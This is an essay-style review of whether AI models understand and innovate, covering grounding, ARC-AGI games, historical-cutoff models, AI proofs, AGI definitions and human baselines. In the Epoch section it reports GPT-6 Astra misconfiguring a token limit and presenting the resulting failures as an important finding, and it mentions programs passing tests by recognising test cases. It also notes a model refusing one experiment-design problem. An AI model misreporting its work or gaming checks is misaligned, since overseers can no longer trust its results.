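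The overlap was still small, about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) then found that larger networks score higher on such measures partly for statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, the similarity in overall arrangement largely disappeared, although the networks still placed some of the same items close together. So text and pictures seem to teach some of the same similarities between items, but there is little evidence yet that they lead to the same overall arrangement.

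Language may also help systems that learn from images. Lupyan and colleagues cite research in which adding language to networks trained on images made their representations much more like those in people. In a note from May 2026, Rothschild writes that newer systems trained mainly on video, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, would not significantly change his argument that general reasoning depends on language, though he offers this as a judgement rather than a test result.

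### Which claims about grounding survive

The results are strong evidence against Locke's version of the claim, that someone without the relevant sense can only repeat words. Both blind people and language models know which colours are similar and which objects are likely to be colourful. A more modest claim, that learners without senses and bodies will know less about smells and movements than about treaties, has held up better. But the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask, and Wu and colleagues reduced it using only numbers from people who have bodies.

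Hardly any of this bears on the claim that finding things out requires contact with the world. The experiments were about words, and people had already seen and touched the things those words describe.

Some critics' arguments do not depend on how well a system performs. Even a perfect correlation with human ratings would not refute the claim that words mean nothing to a system with nothing at stake, the claim that only someone who has seen red knows what it is like, or Searle's Chinese room argument. Bakshi similarly denies that success on existing benchmarks can show that a system meets requirements such as grounding. These positions may be right, but their defenders are not always consistent. Anyone who holds that a model would not understand smells even if it answered every question about them correctly cannot also use its wrong answers as proof that it doesn't.

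## Whether models go beyond what people have written

If language models are a cultural technology like a library catalogue, which can direct a reader to every published theory but cannot add one, they should be good at passing on what people have written and poor at producing anything else. Someone who thinks that models share in human intelligence should expect more of them, because a person who masters the mathematics of her time can often prove something new with it. But what counts as new ranges from tracing a circle around a teapot, which is new to a child who has only seen people pour tea, to general relativity, which was new to everyone.

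### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik gave children, adults and language models two kinds of question about everyday objects. The imitation questions were about which object usually goes with a given tool. The innovation questions were about what to use when the usual tool was missing. For example, the choices for drawing a circle without a compass included a ruler, which people often keep beside a compass but doesn't help, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace.

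People and GPT-4 did about equally well on imitation, scoring 84.9% and 83.3%. On innovation, adults chose a suitable object 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. The three researchers concluded that learning from text may not be enough to invent new uses for tools.

*Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) points out that GPT-4 scored 9.3 percentage points below the children, while the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody concluded from this larger gap that children cannot innovate. The experiment was also multiple choice, so it tested whether a system can recognise a new use, which is easier than thinking of one. Both models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Later tests are much harder, and models have to work out for themselves what the task is.

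### Learning an unfamiliar game

François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which dates from 2019, is "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", in the wording of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests he designed. Without most of its technical detail, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{G}{P + E}$$

- $G$ is the difficulty of generalising: how much of what the task requires goes beyond the examples the system practised on.
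- $P$ is the relevant knowledge that the system had before it began.
- $E$ is the relevant experience that it gained while learning.

If two people become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, and one of them has played similar games for years, the other has shown more intelligence.

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Models that had only been pre-trained did badly on these puzzles, whatever their size, and still did in early 2026. Scores rose once developers trained models to reason at length before answering. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 now gets 98.5% on this test and 95.8% on its harder successor. So models needed further training, beyond predicting human text, to solve simple new puzzles.

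ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a coloured grid and a few permitted actions, and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player uses, because each action provides information about the game. ARC Prize says this measures how efficiently a player turns information into a working strategy. The number of actions corresponds to $E$ in Chollet's formula.

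ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one, but an ordinary player did not solve them all. On the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level, so it excludes those who got stuck.

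Models improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%, using on average about half as many actions per level as the human baseline.

That score depended on the software around the model, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the software condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for newer models:

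| Model | Standard set-up | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The higher scores seem better to compare with people's, because the human players could remember why they had made each move. A person who forgot this after every move would also do badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had looked much weaker than its work in mathematics suggested.

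While playing, GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to plan changes to the lengths of coloured mechanisms. When the testers let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a guarded maze, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what had happened. The model knew about mazes from human writing, but nobody had published a guide to this game, so it had to work out for itself how this maze behaved.

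The score leaves out $P$, the knowledge a player brings to the game. GPT-6 Astra's training text included writing about puzzles and video games, and the human players had experience with games, locks and mazes, but nobody has measured this prior knowledge for the model or the players. The foundation does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the model a genuine advance but expected it to do best where a program can verify the answers.

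### Doing more with less

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also emphasize efficiency, but in the use of ideas. They distinguish capability, which is success at particular tasks, from intelligence, which is solving many problems with a few easily adapted concepts. A calculator is highly capable, but it can't recognize similarities between its methods or turn an old rule into a new one. A gifted mathematician may be bad at arithmetic and still explain a great deal with a few basic ideas.

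Krakauer and colleagues use the inverse square law as an example of an idea that applies to many problems. If something spreads out evenly from a point, then at distance $r$ it covers a sphere of area $4\pi r^2$, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. Somebody who understands this for light can apply it, with small changes, to sound, gravity and electric charge. If they instead memorised four separate formulas, they would pass the same exam but be less likely to recognise a fifth case. Krakauer and colleagues call using one idea in this way "more with less" and memorising separate formulas "more with more". In 2025 they thought language models had shown at best "more with more".

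They do not deny that culture is important. They describe human cultural evolution as people passing on ever more compact symbols and methods, which is close to what Henrich and Muthukrishna say about number systems. But they conclude that the more of the world people have described in text, the less a model needs ideas of its own to do well, because it could absorb the descriptions one by one.

GPT-6 Astra's notes on the games are evidence against this, at least for one kind of task. The shorthand reduced a grid of 4,096 cells to a few rules, and the model planned with those rules and needed few actions. Krakauer and colleagues said this use of a compact description was missing. By their other standard, economy of energy, the model did very badly. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817. The run excluded the 25 public games, so it covered at most 110 of the 135 and cost at least $170 per game. The human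 players received about $13 per game, and ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a brain for that long would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Meeting one standard doesn't require meeting the other. A proof that uses one good idea is just as clever if finding it took a lot of electricity. But if the electricity was used to try millions of possibilities until one worked, the system probably had few good ideas to guide it.

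### Training on text from before a discovery

A direct way to test whether a model can come up with a new idea is to leave a known discovery out of its training data and see whether the model can reach it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test, which Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* calls the "Einstein Test". Developers would train a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said a system that managed this would have general intelligence.

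The first difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the training texts. Texts may carry the wrong date, and a scan of an old book may include a modern preface. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measure how well the model predicts a description of each event, then ask it questions about the event. A model from 1913 should predict descriptions of later events less well and be unable to answer questions about them. The measurements for models of this kind do change around the date when their training texts end.

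In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on text from before 1931. The model was worse at predicting descriptions of events after that date, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. To test whether it could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, they showed it several Python functions and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The model solved some of the problems. Its training text contained no computer programs, so it was using something it had learned from old prose, perhaps how to continue a pattern, for a purpose that did not exist when people wrote that prose.

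Attempts to rediscover physics have mostly failed. *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model whose training text ends in 1900. Its developer told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers merely sounded like the physics of the period. The article also reports that the model whose training text was meant to end in 1930 sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, so its training text probably included some later writing.

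These failures are weak evidence about what models in general can do. The historical models are small and have had much less text and training than current ones, and modern models of that size would not discover general relativity either. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the developer of Machina Mirabilis gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a man in a lift, which is a large part of the discovery.

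### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics avoid the danger of leaked answers, because no proof exists yet. Many are also known to be hard, since good mathematicians have spent years on them.

The best known was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It implies, for example, that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge contributed a good deal, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*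 (2026), quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

People seem to have contributed less to a result on the invariant subspace problem. In three dimensions, every linear transformation maps some line or plane through the origin into itself, as a globe's rotation does with its axis. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space, a kind of space that can have infinitely many dimensions. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

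Famous successes may be exceptions, so it helps to know how often a model fails. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is more impressive than it would be on an exam, because no one had the answers to these problems.

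A defender of the tool view could describe the Riemann proof as the work of a mathematician with a powerful instrument, and Alpöge's account leaves some room for that. But the description fits OpenAI's manuscripts badly. If someone types a question and a system returns a correct proof that no person has thought of, people have contributed the question and the earlier mathematics. A professor who suggests a problem to a student contributes about as much, but the student still gets credit for the proof.

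The proofs also bear on Krakauer and colleagues' distinction. The seventeen-million-line proof looks like "more with more", although a 76,000-line version followed within days. The counterexample fits on five pages, which is very compact for a solution to an old problem.

### Learning from a checker

Sutton complained that imitation gives a network no way to find out that it is wrong. Reinforcement learning provides one. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is the clearest example because it learned without any human games. It started with the rules of chess and random weights, and played against itself. Its network looks at a position and produces a forecast of the result and a probability for each possible move. A search program uses these to explore how the game might go on, and usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After the game, the training program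 reduces the error

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

- $z$ is the actual result of the game: $+1$ for a win, $0$ for a draw and $-1$ for a loss.
- $v$ is the result that the network had forecast.
- $\pi_a$ is how strongly the search favoured move $a$.
- $p_a$ is the probability that the network had given to that move.

The first term comes from the rules of chess alone. The second has the same form as the error in pre-training, but its target is a move that the search found rather than one that a person wrote down. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. In later research, four grandmasters studied positions chosen to illustrate AlphaZero's ideas and became better at finding its moves, so ideas that no human had taught AlphaZero entered human culture.

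Developers use the same principle when they train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. After many rounds, the model may rely on methods that are rare or absent in human writing.

Human text still contributes far more information than a verdict of right or wrong. The verdict carries at most one bit, while a sentence of 100 letters carries about 100 bits by Shannon's estimate. But the verdict is about the model's own attempt. A textbook can't provide that feedback, because its author didn't know what mistakes the model would make.

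Whether a proof checker gives a model contact with a world depends on what people want from such contact. A checker offers no sights or smells, and it can't teach a model how dough feels. But if people want something independent of human opinion that can prove a learner wrong, a checker provides it. A gap in a proof remains a gap even if every mathematician has overlooked it. People invented the rules of chess and the axioms of mathematics, but they did not choose what follows from them and have often been surprised by it. Still, as Sutton objects, mathematics differs from the physical world, which limits what a model can find out this way.

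A checker can also accept work that doesn't solve the intended problem. A program may pass its tests because it recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Lean accepts a valid proof of the statement it is given, even if that statement differs slightly from the intended theorem. Most questions in history, medicine or politics have no automatic checker.

### Recombination and the choice of a question

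Critics can accept all these results and still say that the models merely recombined known techniques. This is probably true of many of the proofs, but it is also true of most human inventions. In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues examined American patents from 1790 to 2010 using the patent office's technology codes. New combinations of existing technologies kept appearing at a steady rate, while entirely new technologies became much rarer. The collective-brain account of invention predicts this pattern.

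The word "merely" also understates how hard it is to find a useful combination. A thousand known methods, taken three at a time, can be combined in about 166 million ways, nearly all of them useless for a given problem. A system that finds a useful one in a reasonable number of attempts must have some sense of which methods work well together. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions rather than trying every possibility. Mullainathan adds that it still combined ideas from the mathematical literature, and that Einstein's discovery was of a different kind.

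In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three forms of reasoning. Someone who knows that rain wets the street, and sees rain, can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who has often seen the street wet after rain can infer the general rule. Someone who finds the street wet on a dry day might propose a new explanation, such as a burst pipe. Philosophers call this third form *abduction*. Zahavy argues that Einstein needed abduction to arrive at general relativity, because he had too little data to infer the theory and no premises from which to deduce it. In his view, language models can do the first two forms of reasoning but are "structurally incapable" of the third.

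The proofs of 2026 do not refute Zahavy, since a proof starts from premises that people have already accepted. The games are a harder case for his view, because GPT-6 Astra was good at proposing explanations from very little evidence, such as guessing after a few moves that a coloured square is a patrolling guard. But people had designed the games to be solvable, with familiar kinds of rules, so the jumps from evidence to explanation were short. Zahavy may be right about longer jumps, but no one has shown that the limitation is structural, as he says.

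Some evidence suggests that models recognise a major scientific reinterpretation mainly because they have read about it. Einstein's theory, for example, shared many equations with Hendrik Lorentz's but changed what "time" and "length" meant in them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion weights pairs of rival theories from three historical episodes and two invented ones, and asked which theory reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names, but in only 48% when the names were replaced, which is no better than guessing. It recognised Einstein's theory every time, even with the names replaced. The model and the test were both small, and the strongest current models might do better. *InquiTree* (2026) found a similar weakness in research agents, which did worse on scientific papers from after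 their training data ended than on earlier ones.

Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely long before any model worked on it. Faisal reports that the organisers of the ARC tests think AI has shown that it can work through open problems once somebody has formalised them in this way, and that their next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. Max Planck's work shows why the difference matters. In 1900 he had a formula for the radiation of hot bodies that agreed well with the measurements. A checker that compared formulas with data would have marked it correct, and training on that mark would not have rewarded a model for going further. Planck went on because he could not explain why the formula worked, and this led him to the idea that energy comes in separate amounts.

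## Which people models should be compared with

Anyone who compares machines with people has to decide which people to use. Very few physicists would have gone on as Planck did, so a test of intelligence that required it would exclude nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what "a human" can do, and they point out that the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean a median person, an expert in the task's field, or a *composite human*, an imaginary person who has the best human expert's ability in every field.

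The median person is the natural comparison if the question is whether models have the kind of intelligence that people have. Ordinary people have it, so a standard that most of them fail must be measuring something else. Chen told Johnson that people often expect a general intelligence to know everything and solve every problem, "but no individual human can do that". However, the median is easy to exceed in most subjects, because most people have never studied them. For example, someone who knows twenty words of Hungarian is far above the median adult, who speaks none.

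Someone who needs a job done will prefer the expert standard. A patient with a shadow on her lung wants to know whether a model reads X-rays as well as a radiologist, not whether it reads them better than an untrained person. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses a similar standard to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as "most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer, and judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Because his definition requires only "most" experts and "most" tasks, a model could meet it while performing worse than the best experts and doing badly in a few fields.

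The composite human is relevant to how models could affect a whole economy. A machine could take over all the work of a country's radiologists, tax lawyers and translators only if it matched every one of them. Nobody who has ever lived would meet this standard, and Chen thinks that people who apply it are confusing general intelligence with superintelligence.

### An example with ten fields

Suppose there are ten fields of knowledge, each with its own test. The median person scores 30% in every field. Each expert scores 90% in her own field and 30% in the other nine, which gives her an average of 36%. A model scores 75% in each of the ten.

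| | Best field | Each other field | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median person | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Expert in one field | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| Model | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Composite human | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model's average score is more than twice that of any individual, but in every field some expert scores higher. A journalist could therefore truthfully report either that the model outperforms every human being or that it cannot match human experts in any field.

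The averages treat all ten fields as equally important. If one field has weight $w$ and the other nine share the rest, the expert in that field averages

$$90w + 30(1 - w) = 30 + 60w$$

The expert's score is more than the model's 75 only if $w$, the weight given to her own field, is more than 0.75. The model is better than the median person in every field, and the composite human is better than the model in every field, so no choice of weights could reverse the order of either pair.

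The model's lead over the median person is good evidence that it has broad knowledge, but not that it could replace anybody. Employers hire people for what they do best, and an accountant's employer does not care whether she knows botany. The model's losses to the experts also do not show that it lacks general intelligence, because each expert would lose to the other nine in their own fields by a much wider margin.

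### Two published standards

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called *Levels of AGI*. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, they separated depth, which is how well a system does particular tasks, from breadth, which is how many kinds of task it can do. The levels of depth refer mostly to skilled adults:

| Level | How well the system performs |
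|---|---|
| Emerging | As well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as well as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as well as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a system that translates Hungarian is compared with people who know Hungarian. This removes the problem of the tourist. But the comparison group changes with every task, and a system that was merely "competent" at everything would have a range that no individual has. The result also depends on who counts as skilled. In the ten-field example, a model that scores 75% is below all the experts, so it doesn't reach the competent level if only they count. The same score might put it in the top 10% if the group includes everyone who once took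 a university course in the field.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". It explicitly rejects comparison with the combined knowledge of all educated people, a standard it describes as superhuman. It also leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge.

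Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory. They give ten broad abilities a weight of 10% each, and under each they list narrower abilities with sample tasks, many of them adapted from tests for people. An assessor might ask what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, or check whether the system still remembers the gist of a story from an earlier session. The questions are not fixed, so developers cannot easily train a model on the answers, but two assessors might reach different scores.

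| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are from October 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The differences between abilities are more interesting than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories. A person who could not form new memories would need constant care but would lose only ten points out of 100 on this scale.

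*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes up this problem. In people, an extreme weakness in one area usually causes trouble in many others, so the article argues that a total should reflect adequacy in every area. It compares totals for different values of an exponent $p$, in averages of the form

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on ability $i$, written as a fraction, and a smaller $p$ makes it harder for strong abilities to compensate for weak ones. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With $p = 0.5$ it gets 49%. As $p$ approaches zero, GPT-5's total does too, because it scored zero on one ability, memory. Choosing $p$ therefore means deciding how much a weakness should matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition most strictly, as requiring a match across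 the whole profile, and concludes that the models tested in 2025 did not pass. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system that performs well only when prompted should count.

The standard is probably higher than its name suggests. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many lawyers have forgotten their chemistry and many chemists never studied art history, so an adult who could answer all of these would be unusually well educated. The checklist therefore comes closer to a composite human than Hendrycks and colleagues intended. Giving the whole set to a few hundred graduates would show how much closer.

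### How human baselines go wrong

A *human baseline* is the score of such a group under stated conditions. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and argued that researchers often construct and document them too poorly to support claims that a model outperforms people.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of how well people perform. If five out of ten people solve a puzzle, the share of the whole population who could solve it might plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Using the best person in the sample as the baseline adds another problem, because the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one. Suppose experts in some field average 60 points, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The best of three experts will score about 68 on average, and the best of 24 about 79. A model that scores 72 would usually beat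 the best expert in a study of three but lose to the best in a study of 24.

Bored participants also lower the human baseline. Suppose people who pay attention get 90% on a test with four options per question, but a fifth of the participants click at random to collect their fee. The group will average 77%, and a model with 80% will seem better than people. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying for correct answers and by including a few very easy questions to identify who isn't reading.

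The people and the model may also get unequal preparation. In the study of nested sentences that Andrew Lampinen criticised, this gave the people an advantage. The same kind of error can favour the model, for instance if it can search the web while the people work from memory, or if it gets 100 attempts and they get one.

A test can also be too easy to separate good players from excellent ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, report results for models playing the strategy game Slay the Spire. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its games at the basic difficulty, so no player could do much better. At the highest difficulty it wins 17% and the best model wins 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

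Some tasks have no answer key, so researchers have to compare a model's judgement with people's. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They let experienced researchers discuss their disagreements and used only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. Even so, they estimate that human researchers agree with these judgements only 77% of the time. The model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about ten points either way because there were only 92 pairs of proposals. The model was worse than people at predicting what experts prefer, but it is less certain that it was worse at recognising good research, since nobody had carried out the proposals.

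### Comparisons with professionals

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

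In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judge AI models by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The three count a task with that score as failed because they would reject such work from a colleague or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

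Newer models did better in November, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on an analysis of a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

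These results are strong evidence that a model could not yet take over an Epoch employee's job. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, since most well-educated adults would also fail to produce a publishable research report on their first day with no feedback. There were no passes partly because Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task before the October results, as Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt.

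Results are similar across a wider range of freelance jobs. For its Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety has judges compare an AI's work on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis with what a paid professional produced. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5's work was at least as good in 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best AI agent when the index began. An AI could match professionals without scoring 100%, because two equally good professionals would each sometimes do the better job.

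In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the human expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Another AI model wrote the code for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours, spread over at most 120 hours.

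The baseline was the best human attempt at each problem, so the model was compared with the best work of several experts rather than with one person. But there were only 24 experts for eight problems. If each expert tried only one, the model had to beat the best of about three people on each problem, which is much easier than beating the best of 24. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one problem, so its result comes from the other seven.

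The conditions were equal in computing time but not in cost. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the model could have made about 32 attempts for the price of one by an expert. This difference matters to a company deciding whom to employ, but a higher salary does not make the expert less intelligent.

Jaffe and Sherburn also assessed the originality of 540 solutions by models and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts introduced no new methods either. Of their solutions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known methods, and 8% changed one of the methods. Critics who hold the lack of invention against the models would have to hold it against these experts too.

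TasteVal and Epoch's test probably disagree because they reward different things. In TasteVal, a program quickly scores each solution, so it is always clear whether an experiment has helped. An Epoch employee has to judge for herself whether a chart is cluttered or a finding is important. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few problems this could be chance, and no experts worked under the same conditions, but it fits what Epoch found. Even in the main test, the strongest experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while the model rarely repeated an experiment.

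### People with books, tools and colleagues

The experts in TasteVal were not allowed to use AI to design their experiments or interpret the results. Researchers often impose such rules to measure what a person can do alone, but that is an odd thing to measure if people owe most of their abilities to one another. The European explorers who starved among well-fed foragers were also cut off, by circumstance, from the knowledge they needed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, add that people achieve their goals only in a narrow range of surroundings, and that nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in the middle of the sky.

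Closed-book exams are a good way to compare students with one another because every student loses access to the same books. They don't work the same way when comparing a student with a model. The student loses access to the library, while the model keeps whatever its weights have retained from it. Examiners can't remove that retained material during the exam because the model can't function without it.

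A fairer comparison might give the people their usual resources. Suppose the ten experts in the earlier example work as a team and pass each question to the colleague who knows the field. If they always choose the right colleague, they will score 90% in every field, like the composite human. If they choose correctly only a fraction $q$ of the time, and otherwise give the question to somebody who scores 30%, they will average $30 + 60q$, so they need to choose correctly more than three-quarters of the time to beat the model's 75%. The team's score therefore depends on whether its members know whom to ask, much as Henrich and Muthukrishna claim that a group of specialists depends on how well its members listen to each other.

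Many real problems also need several kinds of knowledge. If each score is the chance of getting one part of a problem right, and the parts are independent, an expert in one field will solve a two-field problem 27% of the time, the model 56%, and two experts together, one in each field, 81%. The model's breadth gives it a large advantage over any individual working alone, but not over one who can consult an expert in the other field.

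A good hospital or university comes fairly close to being a composite human, so the idea is less imaginary than it seems. This is awkward for some defenders of the view that human intelligence lies in culture, who stress how little individuals can do alone. If human intelligence belongs to the collective, then outperforming individuals is a modest achievement for a model, which would have to match the much greater abilities of the collective.

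The collective standard suits questions about whether models could replace a hospital or a research institute. Like the composite human, it fails as a test of whether something is intelligent at all, because no person would pass. For that, it seems better to compare a model that can use the web and other tools with one person who has the same access. Epoch's tasks come close to this, because the models had roughly what a new employee has. However, they had no colleague to ask, which is the resource a new employee would use most.

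### Whether there is a single scale

All of these comparisons depend on the assumption that people and models can be placed on the same line, with some further along than others. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model of intelligence and reject it. Like Legg and Hutter, they hold that a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it can reach many different goals in many different settings. But they see no non-arbitrary way to weight all these goals and settings. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give a very different number.

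Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why human abilities should set the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they spell badly. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic, and they can't sense electric fields in water as some fish do. Judging people's intelligence by their echolocation, as a dolphin might, would underrate them. Calling a chess program stupid because it can't drive a car is a similar mistake, although they accept that chess programs are much narrower than people by almost any measure.

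The human pattern of strengths and weaknesses has been called *familiar intelligence*. AI is likely to have *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman ability in some areas with surprising failures in others, sometimes within a single subject. For example, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest but a poor score on one for young children.

Psychologists could object that a single scale works fairly well for people, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. An IQ score therefore allows rough predictions about tests a person hasn't taken. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this holds at best for one species. Models already get above-average IQ scores, but we can't safely infer that they have the other abilities such a score suggests in a person.

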